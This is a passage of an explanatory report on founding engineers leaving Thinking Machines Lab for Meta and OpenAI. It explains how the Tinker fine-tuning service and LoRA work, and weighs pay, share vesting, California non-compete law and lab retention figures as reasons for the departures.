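Most of that group did leave later. Lilian Weng announced at the end of July 2026 that she was leaving, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Only Murati and Schulman remained from the original six.

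Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in August. Meta could then count eight founding members of Thinking Machines Lab among its recruits, but it hired Metz from OpenAI, so he belongs with OpenAI's five when counting which company each founding member left Murati to join. The eight may not all have worked at Meta at the same time, since Albergotti reported on 9 September, about two weeks after the news about Metz, that Tulloch would soon leave.

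## What is Tinker, and what skills did building it take?

Tinker's customers write their own fine-tuning programs, and Thinking Machines Lab supplies the computing power. Building Tinker took engineers who could run training across many processors, generate text from large models cheaply, and design software that other programmers would want to use. A large AI lab needs these skills, but nobody has reported why Meta hired Joshua Gross and his colleagues.

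### Who does what

Thinking Machines Lab announced Tinker as "a flexible API for fine-tuning language models". An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program can send to another. The customer writes a short program in Python and runs it on an ordinary computer. Each Tinker command sends a request over the internet to the company's clusters of GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. The clusters do the heavy arithmetic and return the result. To switch from a small model to a large one, the customer changes the model's name in the program.

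Without such a service, the customer would have to find the GPUs and spread the model across them. Memory alone makes this hard. Each weight takes two bytes in the format commonly used for running a model. Conventional training also needs a gradient for each weight, which indicates how the weight should change, and two running averages for the optimizer, the procedure that makes the changes. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, engineers often keep these three extra numbers in a more precise format that takes four bytes per number. Training then takes 14 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for running the model.

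A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 gigabytes of memory to run and 112 to train. Qwen3-235B, the largest model on Tinker at its launch, would need almost 3,300 gigabytes to train, or more than 40 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting memory for the text itself. Engineers must split the model among those GPUs, synchronize them and recover when one fails, which Thinking Machines Lab does for its customers.

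The customer still chooses the data and the training method. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation* describes Tinker as "not a magic black box". A customer with bad data will get a bad model, and even with good data there are many details to get right. The company therefore released the Tinker Cookbook, a free library of working training programs that customers can adapt.

Customers can build most common training methods out of four commands:

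| Command | What the service does |
|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Runs the model on the customer's examples, measures the error and calculates the gradients |
| `optim_step` | Uses the gradients to adjust the weights |
| `sample` | Generates text from the model |
| `save_state` | Stores the weights and the optimizer's running averages, so that training can resume from that point |

### A supervised training step

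In supervised training, the model learns from examples of correct answers. The Thinking Machines Lab tutorial teaches a model Pig Latin, a children's word game in which "banana split" becomes "anana-bay plit-say". The customer supplies seven such pairs.

The customer's program first breaks each pair into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. It marks every token of the English prompt with a 0 and every token of the Pig Latin answer with a 1, so only the answer counts toward the error.

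Next, the program calls `forward_backward`. In the forward pass, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the service looks up the probability of the correct one. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over all the answer tokens. A correct token adds about 1.39 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.25, about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and nothing if it was 1. In the backward pass, the service calculates the gradients, which show how the loss would change if each trained number changed slightly.

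The program then calls `optim_step` to complete one training step. The service moves each trained number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The customer sets the learning rate, which controls how far the numbers move.

The tutorial repeats the step six times on the same seven pairs, which the company admits is not a good way to train. It then uses `sample` to generate eight Pig Latin translations of "coffee break". The correct translation is "offee-cay eak-bray". None of the eight is correct, but some are close, such as "offey-coy eak-bray", so even in this tiny run the model learned the general pattern, though not the exact rules.

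### A reinforcement-learning step

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a program scores them. Nobody has to write out a correct solution, as long as the program can recognize one. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates this with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, and a set of competition mathematics problems.

The customer's program saves the model's current weights for sampling, so the attempts come from the latest version. It then calls `sample` to get 32 attempts at each of 64 problems, or 2,048 in all. The program compares each attempt's final answer with the known answer and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

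Training depends on whether an attempt did better or worse than the model's other attempts at the same problem, so the program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage. If 8 of the 32 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 32 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero. The model can't learn anything from that problem, so the program can discard it.

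The program sends the attempts and their advantages to `forward_backward`, then calls `optim_step`. These two calls make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. The program then starts again with 64 new problems.

The system that generates text and the system that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, partly because of rounding. This difference can bias or even destabilize training. Tinker corrects for it by multiplying each token's advantage by p/q, where p is the training system's probability for the token and q is the generating system's. If p is 0.22 and q is 0.20, the token counts for 10% more.

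In a similar example with easier, grade-school problems, the company expects the same Llama model to reach about 63% accuracy after 15 steps of about a minute each.

### How LoRA works

None of these steps changes the original model's weights, because Tinker uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of extra weights instead.

A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each such matrix W, LoRA adds two much smaller matrices, A and B. The fine-tuned model then uses this matrix in place of W:

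W' = W + (α/r)BA

The rank, r, sets the size of the two small matrices, A and B, and the constant α scales their effect. Training changes only A and B.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 32, Tinker's default at launch, A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so together they have 262,144, about 1.6% as many as W.

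The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so adding it can change every number in W, though not independently. A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 32, and B expands those to 4,096 again. Fine-tuning can therefore change each matrix's output only through those 32 numbers. At the start of training, B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves as it did before.

LoRA also reduces the amount of arithmetic. For a matrix W with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² for the forward pass, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² for the gradients of W. LoRA does not compute the gradients of W but adds 6Nr multiplications for A and B, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. In the example above, this is 68% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

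The saving in memory is larger, because training stores gradients and running averages only for the numbers in A and B. All the pairs of small matrices for a model together make up an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab says a rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 0.7 billion parameters. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so a rank-32 adapter has about 88 million parameters, or 1.1% of the model's total. Training it takes roughly 17 gigabytes, compared with 112 for full fine-tuning, again excluding the memory for the text.

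### How customers share a model

Because the original weights never change, a hundred customers who fine-tune the same model can share one copy of it. For Llama-3.1-8B, one copy and a hundred rank-32 adapters take up about 34 gigabytes, compared with 1,600 gigabytes for a hundred full copies.

The formula also shows how a server can handle these customers at the same time. For an input x, W'x equals Wx + (α/r)B(Ax). Computing Wx takes far more work than computing the correction and uses the same W for everyone, so the server can do it for all the customers' text together, then add each customer's own small correction. Thinking Machines Lab said in its launch announcement that it uses LoRA to allow this sharing, which lowers costs.

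Training works in a similar way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* explains that the company assigns each customer to a pool of machines that perform training steps in lockstep. Each round, which the company calls a clock cycle, can include adapters from several customers. Early documentation put a cycle at about ten seconds. If one customer sends only a few examples or pauses to check a result, the others' work keeps the machines busy.

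The drawback of this efficiency is waiting time. A customer with a handful of examples waits just as long for a step as one with thousands, though the company charges only for the computing each customer uses. A program that waits for the reply to `forward_backward` before it sends `optim_step` can take three cycles per step instead of one, or about 30 seconds instead of 10. The company also asks customers not to set their own time limits on requests, because programs that time out and retry when the system is busy add to the load and may never finish anything.

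### How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning

Tinker offers only LoRA, so its value depends heavily on whether LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. Researchers already agreed that LoRA does worse on very large datasets but disagreed about how well it works in ordinary use. Thinking Machines had an obvious interest in the answer. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, and his colleagues tested the question in *LoRA Without Regret*, published at the end of September 2025, just before Tinker's release.

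They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. For the supervised tests they used Tulu 3, a dataset of instructions and responses, and OpenThoughts3, which focuses on reasoning. They measured loss instead of scoring the models' answers because loss gives cleaner results. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. They tried a range of learning rates for every setup and compared the best results, since a badly chosen rate could make either method look worse than it is.

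| Setting | LoRA's results compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on small and medium-sized datasets | About the same |
| Supervised training on more data than the adapter can absorb | Worse; the model learns more slowly |
| Large batches (many examples per step) | Worse in some tests, whatever the rank |
| Adapters on the attention layers only | Worse, even on small datasets |
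| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | About the same, even at rank 1 |

The reinforcement-learning result is the most surprising, because a rank-1 adapter is tiny. Thinking Machines Lab explains it by how little information the training provides. The model learns something from every token of a supervised example, but it gets only one reward, or about one bit of information, from each attempt at a mathematics problem. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. This argument applies to methods that give a single reward at the end of each attempt. Other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract much more information from an attempt and might need larger adapters.

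Some people who concluded that LoRA works badly may have applied it to the wrong layers, which could explain some of the earlier disagreement. Attention layers relate the tokens in a text to one another, while most of a model's parameters are in other layers, called MLP layers. The researchers who introduced LoRA in 2021 recommended using it only on attention layers, and many others followed. Schulman's team found that adapters on the MLP layers did much better, even when the two kinds of adapter had about the same number of parameters.

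The weakness with large batches probably matters less, because both methods worked best with small ones. The limit on data is more serious. Thinking Machines Lab's rough rule is that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the answers it learns from. By that rule, a rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can handle about 88 million tokens, or 175,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That is enough for many business uses but far too little for teaching a model a large new body of knowledge from billions of tokens, where the company acknowledges that LoRA does much worse.

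The study also found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, regardless of the model. The multipliers recommended in early Tinker documentation were much higher, at 32 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 128 for one with 70 billion. Those numbers exactly match a theoretical formula that the study rejected because it did not fit the experiments. The company had apparently built the formula into its software before the experiments contradicted it, and had not yet corrected the documentation.

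Outside evidence on the main findings is encouraging but limited. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, tested LoRA on writing up clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000, consistent with the study's findings. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the results with the company's free software, so anyone with a few GPUs can check them. The experiments Schulman's team describes in detail used models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Tinker's customers can now train models almost a hundred times larger, and the case for using LoRA on those models relies more on extrapolation.

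### From private beta to late 2026

Tinker launched as a free private beta on 1 October 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product*. It offered 14 models, all of them text-only and all from Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama families. Four research groups had already used it:

- The Goedel team at Princeton trained models to prove mathematical theorems.
- The Rotskoff group at Stanford fine-tuned a model for chemical reasoning.
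- The SkyRL group at Berkeley tested a reinforcement-learning method with several AI agents that use tools.
- Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained Qwen3-32B on difficult tasks in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

In its 12 December 2025 post *Tinker*, Thinking Machines Lab announced that it had ended the waiting list and opened the service to everyone. It also added Kimi K2 Thinking, the service's first trillion-parameter model, and two Qwen models that accept images. Customers could now connect Tinker to any software that works with OpenAI's interface, and test a model while it was still training.

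Gross had moved to Meta by the following March, and Tinker kept growing after he left. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that Tinker has added more than 20 models since its launch, including the company's own Inkling. On 5 November, the company made its newest model available first through Tinker, according to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

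Meanwhile, only one of the 14 original models, Qwen3-8B, was left. The company withdrew all six Llama models and most of the older Qwen ones on 12 June 2026. The table compares Qwen3-8B with four newer models, using November 2026 prices from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*. The GLM and Kimi prices are for versions that can process texts of up to 256,000 tokens, the only versions on offer.

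| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training, per million tokens | Generating text, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 8 billion | $0.44 | $0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 117 billion | $0.74 | $0.84 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 594 billion | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | $14.58 | $12.15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $25.00 |

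A reinforcement-learning step like the one above, with 2,048 attempts of up to 512 tokens each, generates at most about a million tokens. Generating and training on that many tokens would cost around $1.10 with Qwen3-8B and about $60 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Processing the problems themselves adds a little to the cost.

Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, reported that the price of training Qwen3-8B on Tinker would rise from $0.40 to $0.44 in July 2026, while the company's October review mentions price cuts. Huynh estimated that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs directly for small models, but is cheap for short experiments and for some very large models. He wrote this for Beam, which sells GPU time and so competes with Tinker. His estimate is still plausible, because a small model fits on one GPU and the customer therefore gains less from having someone else manage the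 hardware.

Tinker's first customers were mostly researchers who already knew how to fine-tune models and wanted to avoid running their own GPUs. Businesses followed, and Thinking Machines Lab writes that their demands led it to focus more on speed, security and inference. One business customer, the forecasting company Mantic, has used Tinker since launch to train models that predict world events.

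The best-documented business case is the investment firm Bridgewater, which wanted a model to pick out the financial documents that matter to its investors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* argues for fine-tuning on the grounds that a written instruction can convey only what an expert can put into words, while examples of the expert's decisions can convey the rest. According to ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment* (2026), leading commercial models were right about 50% to 78% of the time on these tasks. A version of Qwen3-235B fine-tuned on investors' decisions reached 84.7%, with 29.8% fewer errors. The reduction appears to be relative to the best commercial model, since an error rate of 15.3% is about 30% lower than one of 22%.

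Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab ran this comparison together, and both benefit from a good result. The commercial models included GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models, so the gap may be smaller today. Even so, the comparison shows that a customer got better results by training an open-weight model than it could by writing better instructions for the strongest models of the time.

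### The skills behind it

Thinking Machines Lab says Tinker is meant to give everyone the kind of training interface that frontier labs already use internally. The company is promoting its own product, but several of its founders had worked on training models at OpenAI, so they would know what such labs use. If the description is accurate, an engineer who helped build Tinker has already built a version of something that a lab like Meta's needs for its own researchers. The more specific connections to Meta below are inferences from what Tinker does, because Meta has not said what it wanted these engineers to do.

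Distributed training is the most obvious skill that Tinker required. Its engineers had to split models with hundreds of billions of parameters across many GPUs, fit several customers' adapters into the same training step, and recover from hardware failures without losing anyone's work. By October 2026, the company could update the software without pausing any customer's training, and it had twice moved the whole service to newer GPUs with no downtime. A lab that trains a very large model must also divide the work and recover from failures, and mistakes are more expensive because a single run can occupy a huge number of GPUs.

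Experience with inference may be just as valuable. In the reinforcement-learning example, the model has to write 2,048 solutions before it can learn from them, so fast training requires fast text generation. Tinker's engineers wrote specialized low-level GPU programs for LoRA and a system that moves computing capacity between models as demand changes. The company reports that customers can send tens of thousands of requests at once without getting stuck in a queue. Meta could use this experience for reinforcement learning and for running its finished models in apps with billions of users.

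Product engineering is harder to measure. Tinker's designers reduced a complicated process to a few commands while leaving customers free to invent their own training methods. Other developers have since adopted the same commands. Baseten now has a training service whose commands include `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `sample`, and Twinkle's *Tinker Client* lets programs written in Tinker's style run on a different training system. Copying an interface also makes it easier to win over a rival's customers, so it is not purely a sign of quality, but developers would have little reason to copy an interface that programmers disliked. Inside Meta, the users would be the company's own researchers, who also lose time when their tools are slow or confusing.

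Some of the experience would be less useful at Meta. A lab's largest training runs are for pretraining, in which a new model learns from trillions of tokens. LoRA is unsuitable for that because an adapter is much too small to hold so much information. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the current guide to the product, still lists LoRA as the only training method, although the company had hoped at launch to add full fine-tuning. Meta would also have little use for experience with billing outside customers and keeping their data separate. Building Tinker is not evidence that Gross and his colleagues know about pretraining, though they may have learned about it elsewhere.

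It is also unclear how much of this work any one person did. Gross was at the company for only about the first half of the year that the October review covers, so others probably made many of the later improvements.

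## Why would founding engineers leave a startup for Meta?

None of the four engineers in the April reports is known to have explained the move, and nobody has reported what Meta pays them. Joshua Gross wrote warmly about building Tinker, but the published parts of his post give no reason for leaving. Money is the best-supported explanation for the departures as a whole, but how much it mattered to Gross, Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu or Tianyi Zhang is a guess.

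The most direct evidence is in Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026), the May article that counted thirteen departures. Four people familiar with the matter gave two major causes: huge offers from rivals such as Meta and OpenAI, and the "one-year cliff", when a startup's employees first earn any of their shares. One person who had left said, "I got an opportunity that I couldn't turn down". The person, who had compared notes with colleagues, said some offers to founding members were worth hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years. The article does not identify the person or the new employer.

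The better-known people who left have given reasons other than money, or no reason at all. Thinking Machines Lab said Andrew Tulloch left for "personal reasons". Luke Metz has not publicly explained either of his moves in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Lilian Weng said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position, Axios reported. Within days, news came that she was rejoining OpenAI. People seldom announce that they are leaving for money, so these statements are weak evidence against it as a motive.

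### Pay that turns into cash

In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's careers page offered software engineers $350,000 to $475,000 a year. Sam Agre, who co-founded the recruiting firm People In AI, told Business Insider that he tries to get the attention of ordinary staff there with messages headed $1.5 million in cash "and up". He does this because they are so hard to poach, so evidently even tripling their salary doesn't persuade many of them to leave.

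For founding members, shares probably matter more than salary. Meta's shares trade on a stock exchange, so an employee can sell them soon after earning them. Thinking Machines Lab's shares have no public market, so their owners generally have to wait until the company goes public, is acquired or arranges a private sale, and the shares may be worth far less by then.

Kahn and Goldman described this disadvantage in January 2026 when explaining the departures to OpenAI. They wrote that Google and Meta had given stock on accelerated schedules to AI researchers, some of whom could sell it within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private but had talked about going public within a year or two. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines Lab staff told them that the exits "have more to do with money than otherwise". This is second-hand evidence about people who chose OpenAI,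 but the appeal of shares that can be sold applies even more strongly to Meta.

Some researchers also think they have only a few years to earn this much. Axios reports a worry that AI systems will do more of the work of developing models, which would weaken the bargaining power of the people who do it now. Anyone who believes that has a good reason to prefer cash this year to shares that might pay off in 2030.

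Money did not persuade everyone, though. In the summer of 2025, the startup's staff turned down offers of similar size. Jin and Hagey reported that OpenAI researchers who rejected Meta believed OpenAI was closest to building human-level AI, preferred a smaller company, and did not want their work to serve a product funded by advertising. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still there that August, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not match Meta's salaries, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

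Offers of hundreds of millions of dollars therefore cannot alone explain why founding members refused in August 2025 but left the following winter. One difference was how many of their shares they could take with them.

### Vesting and the one-year cliff

At a startup, shares usually vest over four years. With a one-year cliff, an employee who leaves in the first twelve months gets no shares. A quarter of the shares vest on the first anniversary, and 1/48 of the total vests each month after that.

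This example is hypothetical because Thinking Machines Lab has not published its employees' stakes or vesting terms. Suppose an engineer has a 0.5% stake that vests on this schedule. At the July 2025 valuation of $12 billion, the whole stake is worth $60 million on paper. The table shows what the engineer keeps and loses by leaving at different times, and what the same shares would be worth if investors later valued the company at $40 billion.

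| Leaves after | Keeps, at $12 billion | Forfeits, at $12 billion | Keeps, at $40 billion | Forfeits, at $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $0 | $60 million | $0 | $200 million |
| 12 months | $15 million | $45 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| 14 months | $17.5 million | $42.5 million | $58 million | $142 million |
| 48 months | $60 million | $0 | $200 million | $0 |

This engineer gains $15 million by staying from the eleventh month to the twelfth, and $1.25 million for each month after that. The weeks just after the cliff are therefore a natural time to listen to other offers.

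Now suppose that after 14 months Meta offers the engineer $200 million over four years, the bottom of the range it reportedly offered most of its targets at the startup in 2025. Meta would pay about $142 million over the 34 months the engineer would have needed to earn the remaining shares. Those shares would be worth $42.5 million if the startup is still valued at $12 billion, and would match Meta's pay if its valuation reaches $40 billion.

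Assuming equal salaries, a Meta package has to exceed $60 million over four years to beat this stake at a $12 billion valuation, and $200 million at $40 billion. Cash of $1.5 million a year would add up to only $6 million. So an engineer who leaves has a very large offer, owns a small stake, or doubts that the startup's valuation will hold. Outsiders can't tell which of these applied to Gross without knowing what he was offered and what he owned.

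The $40 billion column is optimistic because it ignores dilution. A company that raises money usually issues new shares, which reduces existing shareholders' percentages. If the new shares came to a tenth of the enlarged company, the 0.5% stake would shrink to 0.45%, and the forfeited part would be worth $127.5 million instead of $142 million. The headline in Business Insider mentions stock options. If the staff hold options rather than shares, the cost of buying the shares reduces the gain further.

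Three people linked the departures to a first vesting date, telling Business Insider that it was natural for staff to consider outside offers once they could leave with some equity. The timing fits some of the departures. Thinking Machines Lab launched publicly on 18 February 2025, and five of those who left, including Gross, moved about a year later, in February or March 2026.

This explanation fits others less well. Tulloch left less than eight months after the launch, probably before any such cliff unless his vesting had started well before the launch. Metz, Barret Zoph and Sam Schoenholz left in January, about a month before the anniversary, though they too may have started early. Individual start dates would settle this, but most are not public.

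The vesting cliff explains when people left better than it explains why. Of the 42 founding members, 29 were still there in May 2026, though most of them had presumably passed the cliff too.

Thinking Machines Lab seems to have thought its share scheme was part of the problem. In March it advertised for someone to design a new framework for awarding equity and help "attract and retain highly sought-after talent". Dan Walter, a compensation consultant, told Business Insider that some in his field now want the cliff to come after five years. That would make leaving early much more expensive, but would also make the startup's shares less attractive to a recruit who could choose Meta's.

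### Computing power, product plans and funding

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so the number of GPUs they can use limits how many ideas they can try. Kahn and Goldman suggest that young labs struggle to get enough GPUs because established companies buy so many chips that Nvidia serves them first. In April 2026, The Next Web put Meta's planned capital spending for the year at $115 billion to $135 billion, more than fifty times what Thinking Machines Lab had raised the previous July.

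But much of that spending serves Meta's billions of users. Kahn and Goldman note that a young lab with few customers can devote most of its chips to research, so the difference per researcher may be much smaller than the totals imply. They suggest computing power as a possible factor but quote nobody who left because of it. Meta's computing power could have appealed to Gross, since Tinker's engineers specialize in getting more work out of large groups of GPUs, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

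The former OpenAI researcher also described frustration inside Thinking Machines Lab about "the lack of clarity on where the product direction was going", but said the company had resolved these issues more recently. Frustration over product direction fits the departures of Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz best. They had reportedly argued with Murati about the company's direction, and at OpenAI they joined the group run by Fidji Simo, who was in charge of products. It fits Gross's departure less well because he had worked on the only product the startup had released.

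Doubts about funding can be both a cause and a result of departures. The Decoder reported that the company was seeking new investment at a $50 billion valuation in January 2026, and that the exits had made investors uneasy. An engineer who thought the round might fail would value unvested shares at less than their paper price. Each well-known departure makes the round look more likely to fail, so early exits can make it easier for others to leave.

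But people with similar skills were choosing Thinking Machines Lab at the same time. It had more than 150 employees by May 2026, and its recruits from Meta included Kenny Yu, who had worked in TBD Lab. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that Meta and Thinking Machines Lab were both hiring from among more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left Elon Musk's xAI. *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* suggests that the startup attracted newcomers because its shares could still rise so much. If so, people looking at the same company and valuation came to opposite conclusions, and the departures don't reflect a general view of its prospects.

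### Former employers and former colleagues

*Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that Gross and Tulloch were both returning to Meta, where Tulloch had spent 11 years. Returning to a former employer is less risky for both sides because the company already knows how good the engineer is, and the engineer knows the managers and the internal tools.

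Six of the people who left Thinking Machines Lab have well-documented careers, and five of them returned to a former employer. Tulloch and Gross went back to Meta, and Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went back to OpenAI. The sixth, Devendra Chaplot, had worked at Meta but went to xAI.

The five-out-of-six figure is weaker evidence that old ties matter than it sounds, because it partly reflects where the founding team came from. Most of its members had worked at OpenAI and several at Meta, the two companies recruiting hardest. Tulloch and Gross had each worked at both, so a move to either would have counted as a return.

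Former colleagues may also have influenced engineers' decisions to leave. Tulloch had been at Meta for about five months when Gross arrived, and he could have recommended Gross or told him what the work was like, though no one has reported that he did. There is slightly better evidence that engineers shared information about pay, since Business Insider's anonymous leaver had discussed it with peers. If an engineer learned that a colleague had an offer of $200 million, they would know roughly what to ask for in their own negotiations.

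### Why Thinking Machines Lab could not simply forbid it

Thinking Machines Lab is in San Francisco, and California, unlike many places, does not enforce non-compete clauses against ordinary employees. In such a clause, an employee promises not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession" or business, to the extent of the restraint. Since January 2024 the section has expressly covered any non-compete clause in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored", so limiting the clause to six months or a single competitor does not make it enforceable.

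California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* applies the state's ban on noncompete clauses wherever the employee signed the contract. It makes including or trying to enforce such a clause a civil violation, and lets employees sue for damages and recover legal fees if they win. Employers had kept putting these clauses into contracts even though courts would not enforce them, which misled employees about their rights, according to the bill's author in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

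The exceptions apply only to people who sell a business or give up a stake in a partnership or limited liability company, not to employees as such, according to the legal software company Vaquill. California courts have also struck down clauses that forbid former employees to recruit their old colleagues, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. If Tulloch did encourage others to follow him after he left, a contract probably would not have prevented it. The rules are stricter for current employees, because they owe their employer some loyalty.

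An engineer may not take trade secrets to a new employer. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Agreements to keep such information confidential remain enforceable, as do most agreements that give an employer the rights to inventions made at work, according to Terms.Law's *Non-Competes Are Generally Void in California*.

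The law distinguishes an engineer's know-how from the startup's property, so someone in Gross's position can use his skill at training models across many GPUs. He can also discuss whatever Thinking Machines Lab has published about Tinker, including how customers' adapters share a training step, because published information is no longer secret. But copying Tinker's private source code or telling Meta about unreleased models could expose him to a lawsuit.

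A company that loses staff has a harder time suing the new employer than suing the employees who left. xAI sued OpenAI after several of its engineers moved there, alleging that OpenAI had poached them and encouraged them to steal source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The allegations might support a claim against some of the employees, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), but they did not include any wrongdoing by OpenAI.

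xAI revised its complaint, and in June Lin dismissed it again without another chance to amend. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). By that reasoning, eight hires from Thinking Machines Lab would not be evidence that Meta did anything unlawful. The ruling comes from a single trial judge, though, and other courts need not follow it.

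Even a better-founded case would be hard to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how xAI could have shown that OpenAI used the stolen secrets. Stolen source code can turn up in a rival's files, but a training method may leave little trace in a finished model, whose weights are billions of numbers.

A lawsuit over the recruiting itself may do better than xAI's. Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates, Axios reported. The judge in xAI's case found that it lacked this kind of allegation about the new employer's own conduct. The coverage of the departures from Thinking Machines Lab includes no such claim against Meta.

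Employers elsewhere can use non-compete clauses to delay such moves. English courts can enforce a clause if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect the business. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly used clauses of six to twelve months at full salary, including for people who work on its Gemini models. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes one former employee as saying, "That's forever in AI". An engineer who left under a twelve-month clause in March 2026, when Gross moved to Meta, could not have started at a rival until March 2027.

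Such clauses delay departures more than they prevent them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a run of prominent exits from DeepMind.

### How long people stay at AI labs

The venture firm SignalFire (2025) made the most detailed comparison of how long people stay at each lab, using public LinkedIn profiles to estimate the share of new employees who were still there two years later. That share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic.

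The Meta figure is nearly useless for judging its AI division. LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI staff separately, so SignalFire counted the whole company, including salespeople and recruiters. The departures also include people dismissed in Meta's mass layoffs of 2022 and 2023, as well as those who resigned. All the data predate Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The figures for the other labs are also imperfect, because LinkedIn profiles can be wrong or out of date. SignalFire counted all employees, although The Next Web later described the OpenAI and DeepMind numbers as shares of researchers. SignalFire's figures cover two years, while Thinking Machines Lab had kept 69% of its founding team after only about fifteen months. If founding members kept leaving at the same rate, about 55% would remain after two years, below OpenAI's 67%.

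SignalFire (2026) gives an attrition rate of about 9% for engineers at twelve large technology companies, including Meta, compared with about 13% for sales and design staff. Most engineers were therefore changing jobs far less often than the best-known AI researchers. This edition of the report has no retention figures for individual labs.

The newest figures for the labs, which Nolan reports from the British data company Zeki, instead measure how many people in research and advanced engineering jobs arrived at each lab for each one who left. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 such people at ten companies. It left out managers and executives, and it may have missed people with little public information about them.

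| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki, reported by Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 |

DeepMind's ratio has fallen a long way from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the study, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

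A lab's ratio of hires to departures can rise because the lab hires faster, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean that people stay longer. If two labs each have 1,000 researchers and each lose 100 in a year, the one that hires 300 has a ratio of 3 and the one that hires 2,200 has a ratio of 22.

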